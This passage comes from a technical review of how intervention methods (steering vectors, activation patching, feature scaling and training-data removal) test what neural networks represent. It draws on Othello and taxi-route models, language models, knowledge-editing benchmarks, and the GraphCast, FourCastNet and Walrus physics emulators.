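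Vafa and colleagues applied their new tests to models trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models' next turns were valid nearly 100% of the time, they usually found the shortest route, and their activations seemed to encode the current location. Yet the models did badly on the new tests. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' predictions contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models also became much worse at finding routes when the researchers added detours.

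A detour is an intervention on the input, and the model's response can be checked against the real map, which determines which turns remain valid. It is the closest equivalent in language model research to Hakim and Masanam's unbalanced low. Rides in the training data follow sensible routes, much as real weather stays close to balance, and a model can predict sensible routes without knowing how the streets connect.

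Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models. The model trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games treated the same board as different states when different openings led to it. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, the championship model also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones.

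Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can make almost entirely legal moves and have near-perfect board probes while probably memorising statistics of its training games. The championship model is a poor example of this, because 5.17% of its top choices were illegal and its best board probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares. We also can't tell from the comparison why it did worse, since championship games are both more strategic than random ones and more than a hundred times fewer. The taxi models are better evidence for the point.

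### Testing the methods on known answers

Known worlds can also be used to check intervention methods, as Shih and colleagues did with steering. They built their steering vector from the outputs of selected attention heads, averaged over prompts that demonstrate a task. On the eight-state walks, steering produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But no more than about 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the directions that store the sign. Someone who looked only at the outputs might have concluded that both methods changed the same internal state.

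They then tested steering on ordinary language tasks, where no known state exists. Each prompt gave ten examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, but with the answers shuffled among the examples. Steering was meant to restore the correct behaviour. They measured its gain as a percentage of the gain from patching in activations from an unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

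| Intervention | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at its working strength | 54% | 82% |
| Same vector, shrunk to the size of the natural difference between the prompts | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation from the unshuffled prompt, patched at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Other directions with the same length as the steering vector | 18% to 67% | −32% to 9% |

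The steering vector was 77 times as long as the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, including the steering vector for a different task, worked better than the one built for the task. So successful steering doesn't show that the vector recreates an activation the model would normally have at that layer. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

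Some researchers go further and build the network around a known algorithm. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The experimenter then knows which component holds each variable and can check whether patching or ablation finds that component. The small transformers in InterpBench, a collection from 2024, are instead trained so that swapping their activations has the same effect as swapping the corresponding variables in a chosen algorithm.

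Makelov and colleagues' copying network is a tiny example of the same idea. They could tell that its patching result was an illusion only because they knew which hidden unit carried the signal.

A method that fails on a network with a known algorithm is faulty. Success is less informative, because a compiled network may keep its variables separate, while a trained one often spreads them over many shared units. Singh and colleagues also object that handcrafted networks don't show how trained ones come to solve their tasks. They propose Othello-GPT as a compromise, since it learned from data but plays a game with known rules. However, its internal algorithm is still partly unknown, and their decision trees only approximate it.

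### From toy worlds to full language models

Othello-GPT is a language model only in that it predicts the next token. Its world differs from the one ordinary text describes in several ways that affect the experiments.

Each of Othello-GPT's 60 tokens always refers to the same square, and the board can be fully described by 64 squares with three possible states each. Even so, the first researchers looked for a representation of black and white discs, when the network represented whether each disc belonged to the current player or the opponent. Someone studying a full language model has to guess which variables exist as well as how the network encodes them, and a wrong guess would be much harder to notice.

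Othello also has one set of rules. The board and the player to move determine every legal move, so an edited board has exactly one correct set of legal moves. A story leaves most of its world undescribed, so several continuations may be reasonable after an edit. An unexpected continuation is therefore limited evidence about whether the model has learned the right structure.

The training data may matter most. Random legal games cover a wide range of possible positions, which helps to separate the rules from habits of play. Championship games and taxi rides come from people pursuing goals, and models trained on them did worse on tests of the underlying state. Ordinary text is more like these than like random games. But there is far more of it, and it describes the same facts in many ways, which could make up for the difference, so the toy results don't settle how well a full language model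 would do on such tests.

Model size and the range of subjects a model covers could also matter. Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters for a single game, enough to learn a separate rule for each part of the board. In a model that has to cover every subject, competition for parameters may favor more general rules, or it may lead to cruder ones.

A few experiments use models closer to full language models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, a 2025 study, applies new probing methods to several language models trained on Othello, including some first trained on ordinary text. The eight-state walks used 7-billion-parameter models already trained on English and computer code. After fine-tuning, these models could keep and update a state. They had failed the same editing test before fine-tuning, so their general training had not given them a usable state for this task.

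Li and colleagues suggest an intermediate step of studying language models whose ordinary training text happened to include game transcripts. The game's rules would still determine the correct answer after a board edit, but the model would have learned the game along with everything else in that text.

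## Editing the internal activations of weather and physics models

When an experimenter edits the board represented inside an Othello network, the rules of the game determine the right answer. For a weather emulator, the laws of air motion can partly determine it. An experimenter can edit an activation, let the network turn it into maps of wind, pressure and temperature, and check whether the maps still obey those laws. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) applies this test to a hurricane in GraphCast.

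### Finding a cyclone feature

MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast for one step from ERA5 maps spaced six hours apart over 40 years and saved 2.39 billion activations from the eighth of its 16 layers. They used these activations to train a sparse autoencoder of the same size as the one Liu and colleagues later used.

To see which features track tropical cyclones, they used maps for 2019–2021 on which people had marked the storms. For every feature they fitted a probe that predicts, from that feature alone, whether a mesh point lies inside a storm. Points outside storms outnumber points inside by about 10,000 to one, so a probe that always answered "no storm" would be right 99.99% of the time. The F1 score avoids this problem. With $TP$ storm points found, $FN$ missed and $FP$ false alarms, it is

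$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

A probe that always predicts "no storm" scores 0. The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48. A probe would get that score if it detected 48% of the storm points and 48% of its alarms were correct. The best single neuron, one of the 512 raw numbers, scored 0.01. The gap between features and neurons is smaller for other kinds of weather. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, a single neuron reached 0.30, and for blocking events, in which a high-pressure system stalls, no feature scored above 0.1.

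MacMillan and Ouellette point out that a feature could look like a hurricane detector but respond only to strong rotation at certain latitudes. They therefore changed the feature and checked how this affected the forecast.

### Scaling the feature during Hurricane Ida

Let $v$ be the activation at a mesh point, $a$ the activity of feature 3243 there, and $w$ the feature's direction. MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied $a$ by $1+\gamma$ and put back the part of $v$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, and the new activation is

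$$v' = v + \gamma\, a\, w.$$

This is steering with a strength that varies from place to place. Where the feature is inactive, nothing changes.

The forecast started at 12 UTC on 28 August 2021, when Ida was beginning to intensify rapidly, and ran for 40 steps, or ten days. MacMillan and Ouellette repeated the edit at every step and ran the forecast seven times, with factors of 0.5, 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05, 1.1 and 1.5. The storm's winds strengthened and its central pressure fell as the factor rose. With factors up to 1.1, the storm kept roughly its original path and died out over land, but with a factor of 1.5 it grew until it was physically unrealistic. MacMillan and Ouellette report that the other cyclones they tried behaved similarly, but show results only for Ida.

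The edit can reinforce itself, because a stronger storm activates the feature more, which makes the next edit larger. Suppose the edit multiplies the feature by $1+\gamma$ and each step strengthens the storm by a fraction $\gamma/10$ relative to the unedited run. After 40 steps, the storm would be $1.01^{40} \approx 1.5$ times as strong with a factor of 1.1, and $1.05^{40} \approx 7$ times as strong with a factor of 1.5. Runaway growth at a factor of 1.5 is therefore poor evidence against the feature, since repeating even a reasonable edit 40 times can take a storm far outside the training data.

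### Three physical checks

MacMillan and Ouellette then asked whether the edited storms obeyed three physical relations. In hydrostatic balance, the thickness of a layer of air follows from its temperature:

$$\frac{T_k + T_{k-1}}{2} = -\frac{g}{R_d \ln(p_k/p_{k-1})}\,(Z_k - Z_{k-1}).$$

Here $T_k$ is the temperature at pressure level $p_k$, corrected for humidity, $Z_k$ is the height of that level, $g$ is gravity and $R_d$ is the gas constant for dry air. Mass continuity requires air that flows together horizontally to escape vertically:

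$$\nabla_h \cdot \mathbf{v}_h + \frac{\partial \omega}{\partial p} = 0,$$

where $\mathbf{v}_h$ is the horizontal wind and $\omega$ the vertical velocity in pressure units. Both relations should hold approximately everywhere, and in the edited forecasts they largely did. An exact match isn't the target, because ERA5 itself departs from hydrostatic balance by about 0.1 K at 500 hPa.

Gradient wind balance applies to the storm in particular. Air circling the eye at distance $r$ with speed $v_\theta$ stays on its path if the inward pressure force equals the sum of the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

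$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v_\theta^2}{r} + f v_\theta .$$

The left side depends only on the height field and the right side mainly on the wind, so the check compares two outputs that an edit could easily have made inconsistent. At Ida's latitude, $f$ is about $7\times10^{-5}$ per second. A wind of 40 m/s at 100 kilometres from the eye needs a pressure surface that rises by 1.9 metres per kilometre. If an edit doubles that slope, the balanced wind is 58 m/s. An edit that doubled every departure from normal weather would double the wind to 80 m/s and fail the check.

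For moderate factors, the edited storms passed because their winds closely matched those MacMillan and Ouellette calculated from the pressure field. The edit therefore did more than lower the pressure at the storm's center or scale up a storm-shaped pattern.

But balance relates wind and pressure at one moment and doesn't determine how fast a storm should strengthen. The wrong emulator of the two-variable atmosphere would also pass this kind of check.

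### Did later layers repair the edit?

MacMillan and Ouellette concede that the balanced storms may reflect GraphCast's ability to repair itself, as language models do after an ablation, rather than what the feature represents. Eight layers and a decoder follow the edit, and any of them could turn a crude change into a coherent storm.

Work on ordinary forecasts makes this plausible. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) studied GraphCast, Aurora and a smaller emulator, ArchesWeather. For each layer, they trained a linear map that converts its activations into the form the decoder expects, to see how the forecast develops from layer to layer. Large-scale winds were close to geostrophic balance from the earliest layers. At scales below about 1,000 kilometres, which include the core of a hurricane, the unbalanced share of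 the wind fell by about 30% through the network.

GraphCast's later layers normally bring small-scale winds closer to balance. However, Beylich and colleagues didn't edit anything, and some of the early imbalance may come from imperfect maps between layers. Their measure, geostrophic balance, also leaves out the centrifugal force that matters near the eye.

GraphCast may also repair the edited forecast over the 40 steps, because after each step it takes that forecast as input and processes it like any other weather. Pangu-Weather turned a low without winds into a nearly balanced one within six hours. If GraphCast adjusts in a similar way, almost any edit that leaves a storm in the forecast will produce a balanced storm a few steps later. An arbitrary direction would then be about as likely to pass as a cyclone feature, so a pass would be weak evidence about the feature.

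The experiment would be more informative with a check of the balance after a single step, layer by layer, to show when the balance appears. It would also help to repeat the edit with random directions of the same size and count how many of those edits pass the same check.

### How strong the storm should become

Even a well-balanced storm can be much too strong or too weak. MacMillan and Ouellette compared the edited forecasts with ERA5's record of Ida, but ERA5 contains only the storm that happened. They did not run a physics-based model from an equally strengthened storm, so they had no reference for the size of the response.

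Such a reference is hard to define because the edit has no physical units. Multiplying feature 3243 by 1.1 doesn't correspond to a known number of hectopascals or degrees, and repeating the edit for ten days pushes the forecast continually with unknown strength. A simpler design would edit only one step and use the resulting maps as a new starting state. An unedited GraphCast and a physics-based model could both run from that state, each with its own control run, and the experimenter could compare their responses, as in the patch experiments with ACE2 and EAMv3.

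Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, targeted real storms instead. GraphCast tends to forecast rapidly strengthening cyclones as too weak. Using MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder, Gu and Last identified one feature that is most active where air rises strongly and another that is most active where low-level air rotates strongly. They scaled each feature within 1,500 kilometres of seven such storms, at every step of four-day forecasts, changing only the activity above the feature's typical level on storm-free days.

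Removing this excess reduced deepening in the median storm by 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the rotation feature. For three control features that are active about as often worldwide, the median reduction was below 0.1 hPa. This is a weak control because the control features had only about 2% of the convection features' activity inside the storms, so scaling them could change little. Gu and Last also tried random directions of equal size, but only for a group of three convection features, and they left the random directions out of their comparison of lost deepening.

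They then amplified the features and measured the error in central pressure against ERA5. The medians below come from their results for the seven storms.

| Forecast | Median error with the best factor for each storm | Median error with a factor chosen from the other six storms |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.4 hPa | 6.4 hPa |
| Convection feature amplified | 2.4 hPa | 7.4 hPa |
| Rotation feature amplified | 2.5 hPa | 2.5 hPa |
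| Average shortfall of the other six storms added | – | 2.3 hPa |

The gain from the convection feature disappears when the experimenter must choose the factor in advance. For Typhoon Haiyan, a factor of 3 raised the error from 1.8 to 9.6 hPa. The gain from the rotation feature remains, but it isn't evidence that GraphCast neglects rotation, because the forecast storms were too weak and any edit that deepens them by a suitable amount lowers the error. The simple correction in the last row did slightly better without changing the network.

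ERA5 is also a questionable target, because its grid is too coarse to resolve the centres of such storms. Its lowest pressures for these seven storms were more than 40 hPa above the best measurements, so an edit that matched ERA5 perfectly would still leave them far too weak.

Gu and Last found a feature in GraphCast that has no meteorological meaning. It stays active at the same points of the model's mesh even when they rotate the whole atmosphere to other longitudes. Setting it to zero increased the two-day error in 500 hPa height by 1.5 metres, or 19%, while removing a feature of similar coverage did almost no damage. They conclude that a feature can matter to the forecast without corresponding to anything physical. As with other zero ablations, some of the damage may come from zero being an unnatural value for the feature. Replacing the feature with its average at each mesh point would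 avoid this.

### One cyclone feature or several

MacMillan and Ouellette edited a single feature from a single autoencoder. Liu and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer with different random seeds and scored every feature on three properties of a cyclone: its position, its intensity and the pattern of low pressure around it. To measure how widely a property is spread, they calculated an effective number of features,

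$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total score for that property. If one feature has the whole score, $N$ is 1, and if four share it equally, $N$ is 4.

In the most closely examined autoencoder, $N$ was about 19 for position, 60 for the pressure pattern and 700 for intensity. The best feature for position had a median F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.20 for the second-best. Across the five autoencoders, the best feature's score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, and its lead over the second-best ranged from 0.03 to 0.31. In one autoencoder, different features best tracked the storm's position and its pressure pattern.

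The phrase "the cyclone feature" is therefore misleading. The edit to Ida shows what happens when an experimenter adds more of one particular direction, but it doesn't show that GraphCast represents cyclones with a single variable. In an autoencoder that divides the same information among four features, scaling one of them by 1.1 would be a different and probably weaker edit. MacMillan and Ouellette also chose feature 3243 because it marks a storm's position well, but then measured the storm's intensity, the property that Liu and colleagues found most widely spread.

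Other directions produce the same outcome. When Gu and Last doubled a group of features associated with rotation, the total activity of feature 3243 around Ida rose by 65% within two days, and the convection group also raised it. Feature 3243 may therefore partly register the strength of a storm that other features help to determine. A direct test would be to repeat the Ida experiment with the leading feature from each of the five autoencoders. If all five strengthened the storm in the same way, the result would be a property of GraphCast and not of one autoencoder.

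Liu and colleagues also compared each layer's leading feature with the cyclone's present position and its position six hours later. Up to layer 7, the features matched the present position at least as well as the future one, but from layer 8 onward they matched the future position better. MacMillan and Ouellette's edit is therefore near the point where the activations shift from describing the current storm to forecasting its future state. Deepening the storm now and speeding up its growth over the next six hours are different perturbations, so a physical reference would be needed to determine which of these the edit does.

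### Steering simulated fluids

A reference is easier to get for networks trained on simulations, because the equations behind the simulations are known. One such network, Walrus, learned to predict the next state of many physical systems by training on The Well, a collection of 16 simulation datasets that includes fluids, exploding stars and chemical reactions.

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) studied shear flows, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. They computed a vortex direction by taking the physics model Walrus's average activations on flows that roll up into vortices and subtracting its average on flows that stay smooth. Subtracting this direction during a forecast made vortices fade. This is weak evidence on its own, because Walrus predicts the change from one state to the next, so an edit that suppressed all change would also keep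 a smooth flow smooth. But adding the direction produced vortices in flows that would have stayed smooth.

Fear and colleagues averaged the direction over space and applied it to other systems. It strengthened convection in a fluid heated from below, and it added rotation along shock fronts in a gas, where vortices form in reality. In a simulated chemical reaction, which has no moving fluid, drifting spots turned into spirals. They suggest that Walrus may have an abstract representation of rotation.

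In the GraphCast experiment, eight layers remained after the edit and could have corrected errors in the hurricane. Fear and colleagues edited the last block before the decoder, so no later block could correct errors within the same step. The physical results were correspondingly uneven. Subtracting the vortex direction with its spatial pattern intact inverted the pressure field, although losing a vortex should have flattened it. Forcing a vortex into a flow far from forming one completely distorted the pressure and velocity fields.

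Fear and colleagues judge their steered flows by appearance and call the flows' physical validity an open problem. They built a "speed" direction from two copies of the same simulation saved at different frame rates, and adding it made vortices form earlier and shock fronts travel further. If the edit only lengthens the time step, each steered frame should match a later frame of the original simulation, and researchers could measure how closely the two agree. To test induced vortices, they could stop steering after a few steps and continue from that state in the simulator.

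Steering can fail even when the physical quantities are known. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) studied three models that generate video by gradually removing noise. Using scenes from a physics simulator, they found that linear probes could read speed, direction, momentum and gravity from the activations. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction made balls that would have rolled left roll right in all three models, more often than a written instruction did. Pushing toward the left never made a ball roll right. They could not build a working edit for the other quantities. They also note that their probes read physical states but don't test the laws that connect them.

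### Emulator layers as a gradient flow

Most of these experiments edit an emulator without a theory of what its layers do. Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, propose one. They treat the activation at each mesh point as the position of a particle in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and suppose that the layers move the particles downhill on a learned quantity that they call a free energy. In the simplest version, with $h_i^\ell$ the activation at point $i$ and layer $\ell$, $E$ the free energy and $\eta$ a step size,

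$$h_i^{\ell+1} = h_i^{\ell} - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h_i}.$$

They support the idea by noting that GraphCast and Aurora change large-scale patterns in their early layers and smaller ones in later layers. Beylich and colleagues, who include Craig and Selz, found the same order in three emulators but offer a simpler explanation. Most of the variation in the atmosphere is at large scales, so a network that reduces its error step by step would correct those first. The observed order is therefore only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

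An internal intervention could test more sharply whether the update is the slope of a single function. If it is, then for any two numbers $a$ and $b$ at different mesh points, nudging $a$ and recording the change that one layer makes to $b$ should give the same result as nudging $b$ and recording $a$, because both equal $-\eta\,\partial^2 E/\partial a\,\partial b$. The test needs no meteorological reference for comparison.

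The result depends on the coordinates, as the two-variable atmosphere shows if one of its steps stands for one layer. In terms of height and wind, the influences are unequal: the wind changes the next height by 0.2 per unit, and the height doesn't change the next wind at all. In terms of the wind $u$ and the imbalance $d = u - 2h$, the same step is $u' = 0.9u$ and $d' = 0.5d$, which is an exact gradient flow with $\eta = 1$ and

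$$E = 0.05u^2 + 0.25d^2.$$

Beylich and colleagues found that the coordinates in GraphCast also drift from layer to layer, so an experimenter would have to choose them before the test rather than adjust them until it passed.

The example also suggests how a gradient flow could explain the balanced hurricanes. The free energy is steep in the direction of $d$ and shallow in the direction of $u$, so after five steps an edit to $d$ has shrunk to 3% of its original size and an edit to $u$ to 59%. If GraphCast's layers worked this way, they would quickly remove the unbalanced part of any edit and keep most of the balanced part, whichever feature the experimenter had scaled. Measuring how fast each part of an edit fades between layers 8 and 16 would test this explanation on the same storm.

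## Which weather-model tests can be carried over to language models

MacMillan and Ouellette could check the result of strengthening a hurricane inside GraphCast because wind and pressure must be physically consistent with each other. Interventions on language models can rarely be checked against such a law. Some weather-model tests need only a second run of the network, so they carry over almost unchanged. Others need an independent answer to compare the result with, so they carry over only to subjects with firm rules, such as family relations, arithmetic or computer code.

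### Opposite signs and a range of sizes

Suppose an experimenter adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the input, measures the response $R(\delta) = N(x+\delta) - N(x)$, then subtracts the same disturbance and measures $R(-\delta)$. The two responses split into a part that reverses with the disturbance and a part that doesn't:

$$\tfrac12\,[R(\delta) - R(-\delta)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\,[R(\delta) + R(-\delta)].$$

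For small disturbances, the second part is negligible and the first grows in proportion to $\delta$. In this linear range, a gradient describes the response. The test requires a quantity that can vary continuously, but it doesn't require a reference.

In a language model, the nearest equivalent is steering with strengths $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ over a range of sizes. The choice of output measure matters more than it does for temperature or wind. Steering that moves the log odds of an answer equally in both directions can move its probability unequally, for instance raising it by 10 percentage points but lowering it by only 1.6.

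Shih and colleagues tested a steering vector at its working strength and again after shrinking it to the natural difference between prompts. In Qwen this made the vector 77 times shorter, so a proportional response would have fallen from 54% of the reference to 0.7%, which is what they measured. In Llama, proportionality predicts about 3%, and they measured 1.7%. The near-total loss of effect at natural size in Qwen is therefore not evidence of a threshold. The direction seems to have a weak effect at every size, and they compensated by making the vector longer. Two points can't establish a straight line, though, and a full sweep of sizes with both signs would take little compute.

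Shih and colleagues also added the steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect vanished unless they waited until late layers to subtract it, and at those layers unrelated directions of the same length also began to change the answer. Before then, the vector had apparently not produced any change that could persist without it. In the atmosphere, by contrast, once a patch of warm air has set off a wave, cooling the patch by the same amount doesn't restore the undisturbed weather, because the wave has moved elsewhere.

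A weather researcher also knows which perturbation sizes matter, because analysis errors have a typical size. For language models, the best available substitute is the natural difference between two prompts, but that depends on which prompts the experimenter picks.

### Breaking a correlation that the training data always contain

Hakim and Masanam's most informative experiment was the one with a low-pressure system without wind, because wind and pressure almost always go together in the training archive. To run a similar test on a language model, a researcher has to know of two things that almost always occur together in the training data, and what should happen when they don't.

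The first of these is hard to establish for a released language model, because the training text can run to trillions of words and includes novels, jokes, mistakes and thought experiments. Even an unusual claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, probably appears in it several times.

An experimenter can get around this by using a small world in which the correlation is certain, as with the Othello boards that no legal game can reach, or by breaking a correlation inside the prompt. Shih and colleagues took the second approach to test what a steering vector contributes. They kept the task the same but reassigned the output labels in the examples, so that the usual word was no longer the right answer. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them, so part of it was tied to a particular word instead of to whatever answer was correct.

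Researchers who train their own language models can control how often a correlation in the training data fails, which weather researchers can't easily do with the real archive. They could train one small model on short programs in which the variable `b` always equals twice `a`, and others on the same programs with exceptions in one case out of 10,000, 1,000 or 100. Testing all the models on programs where `a` and `b` are unrelated would show how common exceptions must be before a model stops treating one variable as a stand-in for the other.

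### What should stay fixed and what should follow

The speed of signals in the atmosphere determines where a disturbance cannot yet have changed the weather. An hour after a disturbance over Japan, for example, the weather over Brazil should be the same as in the control run.

Changing a word cannot affect a language model's computation at earlier positions, but this limit is built into the model's design, so it is not evidence of learning. The change can affect any later position, and researchers have to use knowledge of the subject matter to decide which outputs should stay fixed.

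Work on fact editing has the most developed list of expected effects. Changing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it, which researchers call ripple effects, and leave other facts unchanged. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of several thousand edits, with questions about both kinds of facts. One edit gives the musician Prince a fictitious brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, give Carminowe's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, and name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should not forget Prince's real sister or change unrelated facts about him.

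The table gives the accuracy of three methods that change a model's weights, applied to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL and averaged over three sets of edits. The results include only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand.

| Type of question | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow by a logical rule | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Two steps, through the new fact's object | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
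| Two steps, through the edited subject | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Other facts about the subject, which should stay the same | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

An untouched model would score 100% on the last row, so a successful edit made the model lose about six in ten of the neighbouring facts it should have kept. Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 wrong answers for each combination of method and model. With ROME, the model kept its old answer in 20% to 27% of these cases. In the rest, it gave a non-answer such as "unknown" or a different wrong answer.

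*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) puts the success rate of knowledge edits at more than 90% on the edited fact itself and rarely above 50% on its consequences. It also finds that an edit is more likely to spread to a related fact when the gradients for the two facts point in similar directions. The spread therefore depends on how training happened to store the facts, whereas in geostrophic adjustment the wind follows the pressure because a physical law connects them.

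*RIPPLECOT* (2024) describes two-step questions as the hardest kind and notes that accuracy falls as the number of steps grows. In the figures above, two-step questions are hardest only for MEND, while the logical rules are harder for ROME and MEMIT.

Cohen and colleagues' simplest method suggests that a failed ripple test after a weight edit is stronger evidence against the edit than against the model's knowledge of how facts depend on one another. The method left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that". It beat ROME by 29 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and by more than 10 on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. LLaMA could therefore work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt. Changing the weights of one layer produced the new answer but didn't change whatever the model uses to derive the related answers.

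Current models would probably score higher than these percentages, because the models tested date from 2019 to early 2023 and ROME's results improved with model size. The comparison between a weight edit and a prompt is more likely than either number to hold for newer models.

The list of outputs that should stay fixed is also incomplete. Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two steps of the edit. They expect a change to the capital of France to leave the population of Poland unchanged, but they don't check such distant facts, because there are too many and there is no automatic way to decide which should change. In the atmosphere, the speed at which a disturbance travels and the time since the edit determine whether its effects could have reached any given point on the globe.

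Checking whether a language model's answers are consistent after an edit is like checking whether a weather model's winds are balanced in a storm. Both tests have the same weakness, because passing doesn't show that the model used the right rule.

### Checks without a reference

Chen and colleagues had no trusted adjoint for El Niño, so they relied instead on stability across events, agreement between the gradient and the network's actual response, and consistency with known mechanisms.

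The first two carry over with little trouble. Instead of leaving out one El Niño at a time, a researcher can leave out one sentence template, one set of names or one subject area and see whether the same component still stands out. For the second check, a gradient gives a quick estimate of what patching will do, a method known as attribution patching. If $z$ is an activation in the original run, $z^*$ its counterpart from the other prompt and $\mathrm{LD}$ the logit difference, the estimate is

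$$\Delta\mathrm{LD} \approx (z^* - z)\cdot\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial z}.$$

Running the real patch shows how good the estimate is. As with El Niño, agreement only confirms that the gradient describes the network.

The third check is much weaker for language models. Meteorologists knew about the Bjerknes feedback from observing the ocean long before anyone trained CTEFNet, but most of what researchers know about the mechanisms inside language models comes from patching and ablating other language models. If a new experiment finds name movers like those in GPT-2 small, it agrees with an earlier experiment of the same type, and both may share the same errors. The check has limits even in meteorology. Higgs and colleagues caution that an explanation can fit a scientist's expectations without reflecting what the model does, and that experts may reasonably disagree about what is plausible.

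### Several models under one protocol

Chen and colleagues could rank four networks by the accuracy of their sensitivities because all four had the same grid, variables and training data. Language models differ in how they split text into tokens, in their training text, which is often unpublished, and in what each internal number represents.

A shared set of questions only partly solves the problem of comparing language models, because the models may still be scored on different questions from that set. Cohen and colleagues tested each model only on the questions it could already answer, which left GPT-2 XL with 29% of the questions about recent facts and GPT-3 with 55%. Scoring the models only on questions that all of them answer correctly before the edit would make the comparison fairer, but it would leave fewer questions.

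Edits to activations are harder to standardize because layer 12 of one model has no counterpart in another, but the procedure for finding and editing a state can carry over. Shih and colleagues applied the same procedure to models based on Qwen and Mistral, and in both, the model's next step was usually consistent with the edited state.

The internal route was less consistent, even within one model family. The Qwen models had learned two eight-state worlds that differ only in how moves combine. In the first world, removing a single attention connection in layer 22 eliminated 94% of an edit's effect. In the second, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and a route of four connections accounted for about 69%. Models can thus respond similarly under the same protocol even when different components are responsible, so researchers should report the responses and the components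 separately.

### Removing a class of events from the training data

The most direct way to test whether a network needs to have seen something is to train it without that thing. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with the emulator FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They created gray swans, events that are physically possible but absent from the record, by deleting every ERA5 map from 1979–2015 in which pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. In that dataset, 988 hPa corresponds roughly to a Category 3 storm. The team tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023.

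| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the maps removed, all strong storms kept | about the same |
| Every map with a strong tropical storm removed, also a quarter | strengthening stalls near 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed only in the Western Pacific | partly successful there |
| Strong storms removed only in the North Atlantic | partly successful there |

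The random removal controls for the network having less data. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each version, from different random starting weights, to separate the effect of the data from chance. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

The FourCastNet network trained without strong tropical storms did as well as the others on the usual global error scores and on Category 1 and 2 storms. But when a forecast started from a storm stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. The data still included equally deep lows outside the tropics, which have a different source of energy and a different relation between pressure and wind. Training on these lows didn't help the network forecast strong tropical storms, but training on strong storms in another ocean did. FourCastNet seems to have learned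 a separate relation for each kind of storm, which holds only within the range of intensities in its training data, whereas the physical equations also apply at higher intensities.

A balance check would have missed this, because the winds within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre failed to balance the pressure field in all the networks examined, and the network trained on all the data did no better than the one trained without strong storms.

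Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet. They expect other emulators to share the failure, but this has not been shown. The result may also depend on when training stops. Baiman, Mahesh and Barnes (2026), in *Watch an AI Weather Model Learn (and Unlearn) Tropical Cyclones*, saved every checkpoint while SFNO trained and found that for some storms it learned something about intensity and later lost it. The loss occurred in unusually moist surroundings, and they suggest that the network may have unlearned the relation between moisture and intensity. They did not change the data, so the evidence is observational, but it is a reason to test several checkpoints in a removal experiment instead of only the last.

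Filtered-corpus training is a close equivalent for language models. It removes every sentence with a particular grammatical construction from the training data and tests the retrained model on that construction. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that this had little effect on models' judgements of grammar and concludes that models can generalize from indirect evidence. By contrast, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell to chance or below for three of four constructions at the two largest scales tested. It used up to 5.6 billion tokens, while earlier studies had used around 100 million or fewer.

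The clearest case is words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". At 5.6 billion tokens, the full model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of pairs and the filtered model in 54%, which is indistinguishable from guessing with only 100 pairs. The word order of questions such as "Which girls ran?", another of the three cases, is weaker evidence. The full model reached only 59% on it, so it had learned little that filtering could prevent. Sindlinger and colleagues compared a full model with a filtered one, using one random seed per setting. Adding the random removal and repeated training that Sun and colleagues used would strengthen the design.

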